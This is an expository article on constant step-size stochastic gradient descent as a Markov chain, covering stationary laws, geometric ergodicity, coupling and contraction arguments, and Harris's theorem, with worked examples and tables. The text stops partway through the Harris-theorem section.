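# Geometric ergodicity of stochastic gradient descent with independent sampling, and what the stationary law says about long runs

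## What does it mean to treat SGD as a Markov chain?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an algorithm for minimising a function using noisy estimates of its gradient. In machine learning the function is usually an average loss, f(θ), which measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits its data. Computing the exact gradient of f would require a pass through all n training examples at every step, so SGD estimates it from one example or a small batch of b. It moves the parameters a short way against this estimate, draws a new example or batch, and repeats.

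If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the parameters of a well-behaved problem converge to a minimum. With a constant step size, they generally keep fluctuating for as long as the run lasts, because the sampling noise remains near the minimum even as the true gradient fades. Their probability distribution can still converge. Markov chain theory, the study of random sequences whose next value depends on the past only through the present value, provides tools for working out when the distribution converges, how fast, and to what limit.

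### The update, the kernel and the stationary law

Write θₖ for the parameters after k steps (the iterate) and γ for the step size, also known as the learning rate. The update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − γ g(θₖ, Zₖ₊₁),

where Zₖ₊₁ is the random sample for that step and g(θ, Z) is the gradient on that sample, whose average over samples is the true gradient ∇f(θ). The SGD chain is this sequence with γ fixed and with samples that are independent and identically distributed. Two set-ups fit the description. One is a finite dataset with sampling *with replacement*: every step picks among the n examples with equal chances, whatever it picked before. The other is a single pass over a stream of fresh observations, the case that Babichev and Bach (2018), in *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling*, take up; f is then the expected loss on unseen data.

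With independent sampling, SGD draws the function g(·, Z) from the same distribution at every step, but the gradient noise that a draw causes depends on the current iterate θ. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2018) point out in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* that in least-squares regression, one part of this noise scales with the distance from the minimiser and another part does not depend on θ.

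The transition kernel P(θ, A) is the probability that the next iterate lands in the region A when the current one is θ. For a finite dataset and batch size b = 1, Shirokoff and Zaleski (2024), in *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, write it as the fraction of the n maps θ ↦ θ − γ∇fᵢ(θ) that send θ into A, where fᵢ is the loss on example i.

The chain is time-homogeneous, meaning that the same kernel applies at every step, because neither γ nor the sampling distribution changes. A decaying step size breaks this property, since the same sample at the same θ produces a shorter move at step 1,000 than at step 10. Shuffling the data also breaks it, since examples already used in the current pass cannot come up again, but Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026), in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*, recover a homogeneous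 chain by looking at the parameters only once per pass. If the data source has memory, the iterate alone may not be Markov; Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, handle that case by tracking the iterate and the state of the source together.

Let μₖ be the distribution of θₖ. The kernel carries it forward by

μₖ₊₁(A) = ∫ P(θ, A) μₖ(dθ), or μₖ₊₁ = μₖP for short.

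A single run is random, and on a complicated loss its path is nonlinear and hard to follow. But the distribution μₖ of θₖ evolves deterministically and linearly. If half the runs start at one point and half at another, then at every later step μₖ is an equal mixture of the distributions from the two starting points. However, μₖ belongs to a far larger space than θₖ does.

A stationary law, or invariant measure, is a distribution πᵧ that one SGD step leaves unchanged, so πᵧP = πᵧ. The subscript shows that it depends on the step size. If ten thousand runs start at points drawn from πᵧ and use separate random seeds, every run keeps moving, but the histogram of their positions stays the same, up to sampling error, after one step or a million.

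### Two distances and geometric ergodicity

To say that μₖ approaches πᵧ one has to choose a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event,

‖μ − ν‖ = sup over A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|,

and runs from 0 to 1 (some authors use twice this number, as Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, warn). Wasserstein distance is the least average distance over which mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The version of order 2, common in work on SGD, takes a root mean square:

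W₂(μ, ν) = inf (E‖X − Y‖²)^(1/2),

where the infimum runs over all ways of drawing X from μ and Y from ν jointly.

Wasserstein distance and total variation distance can disagree completely. Suppose noiseless gradient descent halves θ at every step, a case close to one that Shirokoff and Zaleski use. Starting from θ₀ = 1, the iterate after k steps is 2⁻ᵏ, so its Wasserstein distance from a point mass at 0 is also 2⁻ᵏ, which quickly shrinks towards 0. The total variation distance stays at 1, because the event θ = 0 has probability 0 at every finite step and probability 1 under the point mass. Conversely, moving one thousandth of a distribution's mass a million units away changes the distribution by at most 0.001 in total variation, even though the average distance moved is 1,000. A total variation bound controls the error in the probability of any event, while a Wasserstein bound controls the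 error in averages of functions that do not change too steeply, which is often all one needs for a loss or a prediction.

Geometric ergodicity is convergence to a unique stationary law at an exponential rate. In either distance, with Pᵏ(θ, ·) for the distribution of the iterate k steps after a start at θ, it reads

distance(Pᵏ(θ, ·), πᵧ) ≤ M(θ) ρᵏ,

with a single ρ below 1 for all starting points. The prefactor M(θ) may grow as the start moves further out. If one finite M does for every start, the chain is uniformly ergodic, which is a lot to ask on an unbounded space. Roberts and Rosenthal give the definition in total variation and let it fail on a set of starting points to which the stationary law gives probability zero.

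A Markov chain can have a stationary law without converging to it, and Roberts and Rosenthal give two three-state examples. In the first, the chain moves at random between states 1 and 2, while a run that starts in state 3 stays there. Probability 1/3 on each state is stationary, but a run from state 1 never visits state 3. This chain is not irreducible. A chain is irreducible if, from every start, it can reach every region of positive measure in some number of steps. The definition uses a fixed reference measure, often ordinary volume, because no chain on a continuous space can be expected to hit every individual point. The second chain moves from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. It reaches every state, but the probability of being in state 1 keeps switching between 0 and 1. Aperiodicity rules out fixed cycles of this kind.

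If an irreducible, aperiodic chain has a stationary law, the chain's distribution converges to that law in total variation from almost every starting point. This theorem gives no rate of convergence. Its conditions also aren't necessary for convergence in Wasserstein distance. The halving example above is not irreducible, because it never reaches 0 from 1, but it still converges in Wasserstein distance.

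### A chain one can solve exactly

Take a single parameter and the loss f(θ) = hθ²/2, whose curvature is h > 0 and whose minimum is at 0. Let each gradient estimate be hθ plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s². Then

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − γh) θₖ − γs ξₖ₊₁,

with ξ a standard normal variable. The old position shrinks by the factor 1 − γh and fresh noise comes in. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, use this example to explain why training at a constant learning rate, common practice for large image-generating models, has a noise floor that longer training cannot remove.

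From a fixed start θ₀ the iterate is Gaussian at every step, so its mean and variance give the whole distribution. The mean is (1 − γh)ᵏθ₀. The variance obeys

vₖ₊₁ = (1 − γh)² vₖ + γ²s².

Both settle when 1 − γh lies strictly between −1 and 1, that is, when 0 < γh < 2. Setting vₖ₊₁ = vₖ = v gives v(2γh − γ²h²) = γ²s², and hence

v = γs² / (h(2 − γh)).

The stationary law is Gaussian with mean 0 and this variance. With h = s = 1 and γ = 0.1, the variance is 0.053 and the standard deviation is about 0.23. The initial offset shrinks by 10% at each step, so it falls to a hundredth of its original size in 44 steps. Other step sizes, still with h = s = 1, behave as follows.

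| Step size γ | Factor 1 − γh | Steps for the offset to fall a hundredfold | Stationary variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 459 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 44 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 44 | 19 |
| 2 | −1 | never | none |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | never (it grows) | none |

With small steps, the stationary law is tightly concentrated, but the influence of the starting point fades slowly. Raising γ above 1 makes both worse. At γ = 1.9 the starting point's influence fades no faster than at γ = 0.1, because the iterate overshoots the minimum and flips sign at each step, and the stationary variance is 361 times as large.

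Hu and colleagues also solve the model for a step size that decays like 1/k. With their schedule γₖ = γ/(2 + kγh) and the same γ = 0.1, the variance after 1,000 steps is below 0.001, but nearly 2 per cent of the initial offset remains. The constant-step chain reduces the offset to below 1 per cent of its initial value in 44 steps, but it stays noisy.

The example is also geometrically ergodic in both distances. In W₂, the offset of the mean shrinks like 0.9ᵏ and the mismatch in spread like 0.81ᵏ, so ρ = 0.9. Total variation depends on the offset relative to the width of the stationary law. Starting from θ₀ = 10, the total variation distance is still about 0.17 after 44 steps, when the mean is 0.097 from its target, and it is below 0.002 by step 88. Each tenfold increase in the starting distance adds about 22 steps, so the prefactor M(θ) cannot be a constant.

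How special is the quadratic? Dieuleveut and colleagues prove a bound for losses with curvature at least μ > 0 everywhere, when the loss on each sample is convex and has curvature at most L. For any γ below 2/L there is a unique stationary law with finite variance, and

W₂²(Pᵏ(θ, ·), πᵧ) ≤ (1 − 2μγ(1 − γL/2))ᵏ × (mean squared distance from θ to a draw from πᵧ).

When μ = L = h, the bracket equals (1 − γh)², which is the rate of the solvable chain. The step-size limit 2/L becomes the stability condition γh < 2.

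For total variation, the rates are much less satisfactory. *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) proves geometric ergodicity for smooth, strongly convex losses (curvature bounded above, and below by μ > 0) and small enough steps, provided part of the noise has a density that is positive everywhere, as Gaussian noise does. The prefactor in the bound grows with the squared distance from the starting point to the minimiser. The proof gives no usable ρ. The general bounds the paper cites make 1 − ρ of order (γμ)³, where one would expect roughly γμ. In the example, 1 − ρ would be 0.001 instead of 0.1, which would turn 44 steps into several thousand.

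A correct proof of geometric ergodicity can therefore still leave the practical question open. Roberts and Rosenthal give a more extreme example, a target distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that has about half its mass in a spike of width 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and spreads the rest evenly. A standard sampling algorithm for this target is uniformly ergodic, but in any feasible run it will almost certainly miss the spike, and its output will look as though it had converged to the uniform distribution.

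### Two ways to have no stationary law

Suppose the dataset has two examples, with losses f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = −x. Shirokoff and Zaleski list this as a special case of SGD. The average loss is zero everywhere, so every point is a minimum. Each step moves the iterate by γ to the left or right with equal probability, which is a random walk. The samples are independent, the gradient estimates are unbiased, the noise is bounded and the kernel never changes, but nothing pulls the iterate back. After k steps the variance is kγ², so with γ = 0.1 the standard deviation reaches 10 after 10,000 steps and 100 after a million.

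The walk has no stationary law. Growing variance from a fixed start alone does not prove this, because a stationary law could have infinite variance. After k steps, the walk's displacement lies on a grid of spacing γ, and the probability of its most likely value falls like 1/√k (about 0.8 per cent at k = 10,000). A bounded interval contains only a fixed number of grid points, so the probability of finding the iterate there tends to zero from any starting distribution. Under a stationary law, that probability would be the same at every step, so it would have to be zero for every bounded interval, which is impossible for a probability distribution. The formula for the quadratic is consistent with this, since v grows without limit as h goes to 0.

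If the step is too large, the pull towards the minimum is so strong that the iterate overshoots. In the quadratic model at γh = 2, each step takes the iterate to the mirror image of its old position plus noise, and the variance rises by γ²s². At γh = 2.1, an initial offset of 1 grows to almost 14,000 after 100 steps. With many parameters, the direction with the highest curvature limits γ, and the flattest direction determines how quickly the chain forgets its starting point. If curvatures range from 1 down to 0.001, then γ = 0.1 is comfortably stable, but the flattest direction still needs about 46,000 steps to lose 99 per cent of its offset.

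On a loss that is not quadratic, the iterate can stay bounded even when the step is too large for it to settle at a minimum. Shirokoff and Zaleski take the single loss F(x) = −3x²/2 + 4x³/3, which has a local minimum at x = 3/4 with curvature 3, so steps above 2/3 make that minimum unstable. At γ = 1 the update becomes the logistic map x ↦ 4x(1 − x). An iterate that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, but it typically moves chaotically and never settles at 3/4. The chain has more than one stationary law, including point masses at 0 and 3/4, because the gradient vanishes at both points. Its long-run behavior therefore depends on where it starts, which geometric ergodicity rules out.

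### Where the approach comes from

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the method in 1951 with decaying steps, and for decades most of the theory concerned convergence to a point. Georg Pflug's *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size* (1986) studied the long-run distribution of the iterates when the step is fixed. According to Zhang and colleagues, Pflug first lets the chain run to its stationary law at a given step size, then shrinks the step and obtains a Gaussian limit.

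Machine learning researchers took up the idea in earnest about thirty years later. A paper by Dieuleveut and colleagues, first circulated in 2017, combined the convergence bound above with an expansion of the stationary law in powers of γ, and much later work builds on it. *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (2026) sets up the same kernel for a network of machines that each hold a copy of the parameters, and again finds a unique stationary law for γ below 2/L. Zhang and colleagues study convex losses whose minima are flatter than a quadratic's, so that the curvature vanishes at the minimiser. If the gradient near the minimiser shrinks like the distance to the minimiser raised to the power m − 1, their contraction factor per step is 1 − cγ^(m−1) for some constant c. This is the usual 1 − cγ when m = 2, but when m = 4, halving the step size makes the guaranteed forgetting eight times slower.

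## When does SGD forget its starting point because its updates contract?

If two SGD runs start at different points but use the same samples in the same order, then on a well-behaved loss the distance between them shrinks towards zero, even though both keep fluctuating. Eventually they follow practically the same path, wherever they started. Running two copies on the same samples is called synchronous coupling, and it gives a short proof of geometric ergodicity for SGD.

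In the Gaussian example with f(θ) = hθ²/2, the two copies receive identical noise, which cancels in their difference, so the gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − γh at each step. If the noise depends on θ, it may not cancel completely, and proving contraction requires showing that the gradient of the loss shrinks the gap more than the remaining noise widens it.

### The coupling proof

Dieuleveut and colleagues prove their Wasserstein bound for strongly convex losses in this way. Let θ and θ′ be the current positions of the two copies, Δ = θ − θ′ the gap between them, and D = g(θ, Z) − g(θ′, Z) the difference between their gradients on the shared sample. One step turns Δ into Δ − γD, and expanding the square gives

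‖Δ − γD‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 2γ⟨D, Δ⟩ + γ²‖D‖²,

where ⟨D, Δ⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when D and Δ point in broadly the same direction. The middle term brings the copies together. The last term is the overshoot, which always pushes the other way.

Co-coercivity keeps the overshoot in check. It is the condition that, on every sample and for every pair of points,

‖D‖² ≤ L⟨D, Δ⟩.

This holds whenever the loss on each sample is convex with curvature at most L. For a single parameter and a quadratic sample loss of curvature h, D = hΔ and the condition reduces to h² ≤ Lh, so h must lie between 0 and L. Putting the inequality into the expansion gives

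‖Δ − γD‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 2γ(1 − γL/2)⟨D, Δ⟩.

For γ below 2/L, the bracket is positive. The inner product is nonnegative by co-coercivity, so an update with a shared sample never increases the distance between the copies.

Strong convexity comes in only after averaging over the sample. The average of D is ∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ′), whose inner product with Δ is at least μ‖Δ‖², so

E‖Δ − γD‖² ≤ (1 − 2μγ(1 − γL/2)) ‖Δ‖².

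Some samples may have a completely flat loss, as long as the average loss is curved. To extend the contraction from pairs to distributions, we choose the starting pair so that its mean squared distance equals the squared W₂ distance between the two starting distributions. After one step, the pair's mean squared distance is at least the squared W₂ distance between the new distributions, because W₂ takes an infimum over all joint draws. The squared W₂ distance therefore shrinks by at least the same factor as the pair's mean squared distance.

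With μ = 0.1, L = 1 and γ = 0.5, the factor is 0.925, so the squared distance halves in about 9 steps and the distance itself in about 18. The best guarantee is at γ = 1/L, where the factor is 1 − μ/L = 0.9, and a step of 1.5 gives the same factor as a step of 0.5. The bound cannot be improved under these assumptions. Suppose one example in ten has loss θ²/2 and the other nine have constant losses, so that μ = 0.1 and L = 1. At γ = 0.5, a shared sample halves the gap with probability 0.1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so each step multiplies the mean squared gap by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925.

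This compares two distributions but does not yet produce a limit. To show that a limit exists, we can compare a run's distribution with its own distribution one step later. Let r be the square root of the contraction factor and C the W₂ distance that the distribution moves in the first step. C is finite because Dieuleveut and colleagues assume that the gradient noise at the minimiser has finite variance. The next steps move the distribution by at most Cr, Cr², and so on, so it moves at most C/(1 − r) in total, or about 26 times its first move in the numerical example. Distributions with finite variance form a complete space under W₂, so a sequence whose total movement is finite converges to a distribution with finite variance. The limit πᵧ is stationary because applying one more SGD step to every distribution in the sequence only shifts the sequence by one place.

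The stationary law is unique. Two stationary laws with finite variance must be equal, because an SGD step leaves both unchanged but would bring them closer together if they differed. A second stationary law with infinite variance is also impossible, because coupled copies of SGD converge to each other from any pair of starting points.

The assumptions fit least squares well when the data are bounded and the features vary in every direction. They fit logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, less well because its loss flattens out far from the origin, so strong convexity holds only on a bounded region.

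### Maps that contract only on average

Co-coercivity constrains every sample. An older branch of Markov chain theory allows some samples to push the copies apart, provided that others pull them together enough to compensate. It treats each SGD step as applying a randomly chosen map, F_Z(θ) = θ − γg(θ, Z), where Z is the sample. Stenflo (2012), in *A survey of average contractive iterated function systems*, points out that every time-homogeneous Markov chain on a reasonable space can be represented this way, so the only restriction is on how the maps behave.

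Let ℓ(Z) be the Lipschitz factor of the map F_Z, the largest ratio by which it stretches the distance between two points. After k shared samples, the gap between two copies is at most the initial gap times ℓ(Z₁)ℓ(Z₂)⋯ℓ(Zₖ). The logarithm of this product is a sum of independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it is approximately k E log ℓ(Z) for large k. If E log ℓ(Z) is negative, the gap shrinks exponentially in almost every run.

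Persi Diaconis and David Freedman based a convergence theorem on this condition in their survey *Iterated Random Functions* (1999). *A Simple Proof of a Basic Theorem on Iterated Random Functions* (Iosifescu, 2003) restates the theorem with its second assumption. The probability that ℓ(Z) exceeds y must fall at least as fast as some negative power of y, and so must the probability that one step from a fixed reference point covers a distance of more than y. A finite dataset whose maps have finite Lipschitz factors meets this assumption automatically. Under both assumptions, the chain has a unique stationary law, and its distribution approaches that law exponentially fast from every starting point. The convergence is in the Prokhorov distance, which stays small if the whole distribution shifts slightly or a small part of it shifts far.

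Take a dataset of two examples with losses f₁(θ) = 4θ² − 10θ and f₂(θ) = −θ² + 10θ, and let γ = 0.1. The two updates are

A: θ ↦ 0.2θ + 1 and B: θ ↦ 1.2θ − 1,

each with probability 1/2. The loss on the second example is concave, so B stretches every gap by a fifth and co-coercivity fails for every L. But the mean log slope is (log 0.2 + log 1.2)/2 = −0.71, and the chain is ergodic (with a tail index of about 3.8). In the median run the gap shrinks to 6 × 10⁻⁷ of its original size after 20 steps. Its mean is much larger, at 8 × 10⁻⁴, and its root mean square is 0.05, because these averages include rare runs that draw B far more often than A. In about one run in a million, all twenty draws are B and the gap grows 38-fold.

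The mean slope, 0.7, is already below 1, so the logarithm is not strictly needed here, and Stenflo's basic theorem gives an explicit bound. Starting from θ₀ = 0, where either map moves the iterate by 1, the average distance to the stationary law after k steps is at most 0.7ᵏ/0.3, which falls below 0.01 at k = 17. Making the second loss more concave, while keeping A and the constant in B the same, gives cases where some of the conditions hold and others fail.

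| Slope of B | Curvature of the average loss | Mean squared slope | Mean slope | Mean log slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.7 | −0.71 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 1.30 | 0.9 | −0.57 |
| 3 | −6 | 4.52 | 1.6 | −0.26 |
| 6 | −21 | 18.02 | 3.1 | 0.09 |

At slope 1.6 the mean squared gap grows, so the W₂ argument fails, though the mean gap still shrinks. At slope 3 even the mean gap grows, yet almost every pair of copies comes together. The average loss in that row is −3θ², which has a maximum at 0 and no minimum anywhere. SGD still has a unique stationary law, because a draw of A shrinks the gap by a larger factor than a draw of B widens it. Ergodicity alone is therefore no evidence that SGD is minimising anything. Halving the step size to 0.05 changes the slopes to 0.6 and 2, which makes the mean logarithm positive, and SGD then has no stationary law.

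Stenflo regards the step from averages to logarithms as mostly cosmetic. If the mean logarithm of ℓ(Z) is negative and a mild moment condition holds, then the mean of ℓ(Z)^q is below 1 for some power q between 0 and 1. A distance raised to such a power is still a distance, so the maps contract on average in this new distance. In the third row, q = 0.2 gives a mean of 0.985.

### Composing the maps in reverse

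The iterate itself never converges in these examples, which makes its limit law hard to obtain. The standard method is to apply the same maps in the opposite order. SGD applies the newest map last, giving F_Zₖ(⋯F_Z₂(F_Z₁(θ₀))⋯), while the reversed composition applies it first, giving F_Z₁(F_Z₂(⋯F_Zₖ(θ₀)⋯)). For any fixed k the two have the same distribution, because the samples are independent and identically distributed. But they behave very differently as k grows, as one sequence of draws shows for the example with slopes 0.2 and 1.2, started from θ₀ = 0.

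| Step | Map drawn | SGD iterate | Reversed composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | A | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 3 | B | 0.440 | 1.160 |
| 4 | A | 1.088 | 1.208 |
| 5 | B | 0.306 | 1.198 |
| 6 | B | −0.633 | 1.187 |
| 7 | A | 0.873 | 1.201 |
| 8 | A | 1.175 | 1.203 |

The SGD iterate applies the latest sample's map last, so no other map shrinks its effect, whereas the reversed composition applies it first and the maps from all earlier steps then shrink its effect. Adding the map for step k + 1 changes the reversed value by at most ℓ(Z₁)⋯ℓ(Zₖ) times the distance from θ₀ to F_Zₖ₊₁(θ₀). When the mean of log ℓ(Z) is negative, these changes have a finite sum with probability one, so the reversed value converges. The limit is determined by the infinite sequence of samples and does not depend on θ₀, and its distribution is the stationary law πᵧ.

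James Propp and David Wilson turned this observation into an exact sampling method. Stenflo explains that, for some chains, the reversed composition stops depending on the starting point after a finite random time, and its value is then an exact draw from the stationary law. This never happens with maps like A and B, because they are invertible and so keep distinct points distinct.

For SGD with several parameters, Diaconis and Freedman's condition can fail even when the chain converges. In linear regression with batch size 1, the gradient on an example points along that example's feature vector, so the step leaves the gap between two points unchanged in every perpendicular direction. Every map therefore has a Lipschitz factor of at least 1, and the mean logarithm of that factor cannot be negative. Stenflo's version of the theorem avoids this problem by averaging the logarithm of the stretch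 over the samples for each pair of points, and only then taking the worst pair. For example, if the feature vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability and γ = 0.5, each step halves one coordinate of the gap and leaves the other unchanged. Every map has ℓ(Z) = 1, but the mean logarithm of the stretch is below −0.23 for any fixed pair of points, so the chain converges.

### Weaker assumptions for SGD

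Merad and Gaïffas replace co-coercivity with a condition on how fast the noise changes from place to place: the squared W₂ distance between the noise distributions at θ and θ′ must be at most a constant L_W times ‖θ − θ′‖². A step along the exact gradient shrinks the gap by 1 − γμ when γ is small enough. The noise then contributes a difference with mean zero, so the cross term vanishes on averaging, and the squared gap shrinks by

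(1 − γμ)² + γ²L_W.

In the example with slopes 0.2 and 1.2, μ = 3 and L_W = 25, so the formula gives 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, which is exactly the mean squared slope. The condition covers linear regression whenever the features have a finite fourth moment, as well as other smooth convex losses of a linear prediction. For Dieuleveut and colleagues, co-coercivity on average over the samples is also enough, but Merad and Gaïffas note that even this weaker condition is hard to verify outside least squares.

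A group of statisticians has taken the coupling argument further by treating SGD as a nonlinear time series. Li, Lou and colleagues, in *The Stochastic Gradient Descent from a Nonlinear Time Series Perspective*, assume that the average loss is strongly convex and that (E‖D‖ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ Lₚ‖Δ‖ for some p above 1, where the gradient at the minimiser also has a finite p-th moment. For small enough steps, two copies on the same samples then satisfy

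(E‖θₖ − θ′ₖ‖ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ρᵏ‖θ₀ − θ′₀‖,

with ρ below 1. This property is geometric-moment contraction. With p between 1 and 2 it allows gradient noise of infinite variance, which the W₂ results exclude. The authors present it as an advance on Wasserstein convergence because it compares the runs themselves. At p = 2 the difference is smaller than that suggests, since Dieuleveut and colleagues also bound the mean squared gap between coupled runs and deduce the Wasserstein bound from it. The new ground is in the other values of p.

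At p = 2 the step size must be below 2μ/L₂², and ρ² = 1 − 2μγ + L₂²γ². This follows from expanding the squared gap and doesn't require co-coercivity, but the step-size limit can be much smaller without it. With μ = 0.1 and L₂ = 1 the limit is 0.2, whereas co-coercive gradients with L = 1 allow steps up to 2. The smaller limit is needed if curvatures of either sign occur. For example, when a sample has curvature 1 with probability 0.55 and −1 with probability 0.45, the mean squared gap grows for every γ above 0.2.

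Li and colleagues also show that their limit is sharp for linear regression with one parameter. If the feature is a standard normal variable, the limit is 2/3. A finite stationary second moment v about the true parameter would have to satisfy

v = (1 − 2γ + 3γ²)v + a positive noise term,

and at γ = 2/3 or above the bracket is at least 1, so no finite v can solve the equation. Descent along the exact gradient, with curvature 1, tolerates any step below 2. The randomness of the curvature accounts for the whole difference.

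Euclidean distance can be a poor guide when a model has a very large number of parameters and one cares about the worst error in any single one. Li, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend geometric-moment contraction to the norms (Σ|Δᵢ|ˢ)^(1/s) for even s. Taking s to be the smallest even number above log d, where d is the number of parameters, gives a norm within a factor e of the largest coordinate of the gap. Their step-size limit is

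2μ / (max(q, s) L²),

where q is the order of the moment and L is the Lipschitz constant in the new norm. For a million parameters s = 14, so with q = 2 the limit is seven times smaller than at s = 2, even before allowing for L, which itself grows with the dimension. They also need a version of strong convexity adapted to the s-norm. They see no apparent relationship between that version and the ordinary one when s is above 2, so this is a separate assumption that users must check.

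### Quantiles, where the copies need not come together

The contraction argument can fail for a simple convex problem, such as estimating a quantile by SGD. Let θ be the estimate of the τ-quantile, the value below which a fraction τ of the data falls. Each new observation above θ moves the estimate up by γτ, and each one at or below θ moves it down by γ(1 − τ). The loss that gives this rule has a kink and is not strongly convex.

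For the median, τ = 1/2 and every step has length γ/2. If two copies that share the same samples are γ/4 apart, an observation that falls between them moves the lower copy up and the upper copy down, so they cross and end up 3γ/4 apart, three times the original gap. The copies can never meet because they stay on two different grids of points.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators*, prove that a stationary law still exists when τ is a fraction p/q in lowest terms. The iterate then stays on a grid of spacing γ/q through its starting point. Their proof uses Foster's lemma, a drift condition for chains with countably many states. If some positive function of the state falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step outside a finite set, the chain returns to that set quickly enough to have a stationary law. The law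 is unique on each grid, but starting on a different grid leads to a different law.

The chain is also periodic because it can return to a given point only after a multiple of q steps. From a fixed start, its distribution therefore cycles through q parts of the grid and never converges. Wei and colleagues get convergence by choosing the start at random among q neighbouring grid points. For irrational τ, the iterate never visits the same point twice, so this argument fails. They conjecture that the stationary laws for rational levels approaching τ converge to a stationary law for τ itself.

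### From close to identical

As the halving example showed, contraction alone does not guarantee convergence in total variation, and adding sampling noise does not always help. With maps A and B, a run from a fixed start can reach at most 2ᵏ points in k steps. The stationary law gives each point probability zero, so the total variation distance is still 1 after any number of steps.

If the noise is smooth enough, convergence in Wasserstein distance also gives convergence in total variation. Merad and Gaïffas also assume that the next iterate has a density and that moving the current iterate by a distance δ changes the next iterate's distribution by at most Aδ in total variation. One step then converts a small Wasserstein distance into a small total variation distance, so the total variation rate is at least as good as √((1 − γμ)² + γ²L_W), which is far better than the rate in their general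 theorem. These assumptions are easy to check for the Gaussian chain with h = s = 1 and γ = 0.1, where A is about 3.6. Merad and Gaïffas warn that verifying them is not straightforward even in toy examples, since the noise in SGD usually changes with θ.

Contraction is harder to establish for non-convex losses. Suppose the gradient noise has the same distribution everywhere, so that each sample adds a random shift to an exact gradient step. All the maps then have the same Lipschitz factor. If the loss curves downwards anywhere, as it must on the ridge between two valleys, that factor exceeds 1 and its logarithm is positive. Stenflo's pairwise condition also fails, because two copies on either side of the ridge move apart whatever sample they share.

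*Locally Contractive Iterated Function Systems* (Steinsaltz, 1999) shows that the reversed compositions can still converge when a region of strong contraction compensates for expansion elsewhere, and applies this result to queues and random versions of the logistic map. For SGD on a loss with two valleys, a proof that tracks the distance between two copies must account for how often they visit the ridge. Gaussian noise allows a different proof because it gives the next iterate a positive chance of landing in any region, so runs from different valleys can reach the same places without staying close to each other.

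## How is a unique stationary law proved when the loss is not convex?

When a ridge in the loss keeps two copies of SGD apart, Harris's theorem offers another way to prove ergodicity. The copies must keep returning to the same bounded region and, while both are there, have some chance of jumping to exactly the same point, but they don't have to move closer at every step.

Theodore Harris's 1956 paper dealt only with whether a stationary law exists, not how fast a chain converges to it, as *Harris-type results on geometric and subgeometric convergence to equilibrium for stochastic semigroups* (2021) points out. Sean Meyn and Richard Tweedie developed a version with exponential convergence in the early 1990s, and their book *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* became the standard reference.

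### Returning to a set and meeting there

The theorem has two ingredients. A drift condition controls the returns. It asks for a function V ≥ 0 of the iterate, usually one that grows with distance from the origin, and constants λ < 1 and K such that

E[V(θₖ₊₁) | θₖ = θ] ≤ λV(θ) + K.

When V(θ) is large, the reduction from the factor λ exceeds K, so V shrinks on average. Near the origin V may grow, and the condition does not restrict the shape of the loss there.

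Minorization provides the chance of meeting. On the set C where V(θ) ≤ R, there must be a number α > 0 and a single probability distribution ν such that

P(θ, A) ≥ αν(A) for every θ in C and every region A.

One can then take an SGD step from C by tossing a coin. With probability α the coin shows heads and the next iterate comes from ν, which does not depend on θ. Otherwise it comes from the leftover distribution (P(θ, ·) − αν)/(1 − α), so the step as a whole still follows the kernel P. *Stochastic sequences with a regenerative structure* (2012) describes heads as the moment when the chain becomes independent of its past. After tails, one tosses again when the chain next visits C.

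Two copies of the chain can share the coin whenever both are in C. If it lands heads, both move to the same draw from ν, and from then on they use the same samples and stay together. If one copy starts from πᵧ, the total variation distance between the other copy's distribution and πᵧ is at most the probability that the two have not yet met, because once they have met, any given set contains both or neither. The number of tosses before heads has a geometric distribution, and the drift condition makes long absences from C exponentially unlikely, so the probability that the copies have not met falls exponentially.

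The set C must be large enough to contain both copies at once. Hairer and Mattingly (2008), in *Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains*, require R > 2K/(1 − λ). The sum V(θ) + V(θ′) shrinks on average when it is above 2K/(1 − λ), and if it is below R then both copies are in C. They show that a smaller set can fail, using a chain that alternates between the states 0 and 1. The chain returns to 0 every other step, and every visit leads to the same next state, so drift and minorization both hold for the set containing only 0. But copies that start in different states are never at 0 at the same time, so they never meet.

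If minorization held on the whole space, SGD would need no drift condition. *On quantitative hypocoercivity estimates based on Harris-type theorems* (2022) traces this older version of the argument to Wolfgang Doeblin. It rarely applies to SGD on an unbounded space. For example, in the Gaussian chain with γ = 0.1, a step from 1,000 lands near 900 and a step from 0 lands near 0, so their distributions hardly overlap.

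### A distance that always shrinks

Meyn and Tweedie's proof cuts a run into excursions away from C and estimates how long they last. Hairer and Mattingly replace this with a page of algebra. They choose a distance between points that has nothing to do with how close the points are:

d(θ, θ′) = 2 + wV(θ) + wV(θ′) if θ ≠ θ′, and 0 if θ = θ′,

where w > 0 is a weight to be chosen. The corresponding distance between distributions is a total variation distance that counts mass more heavily where V is large, and it is at least twice the ordinary one.

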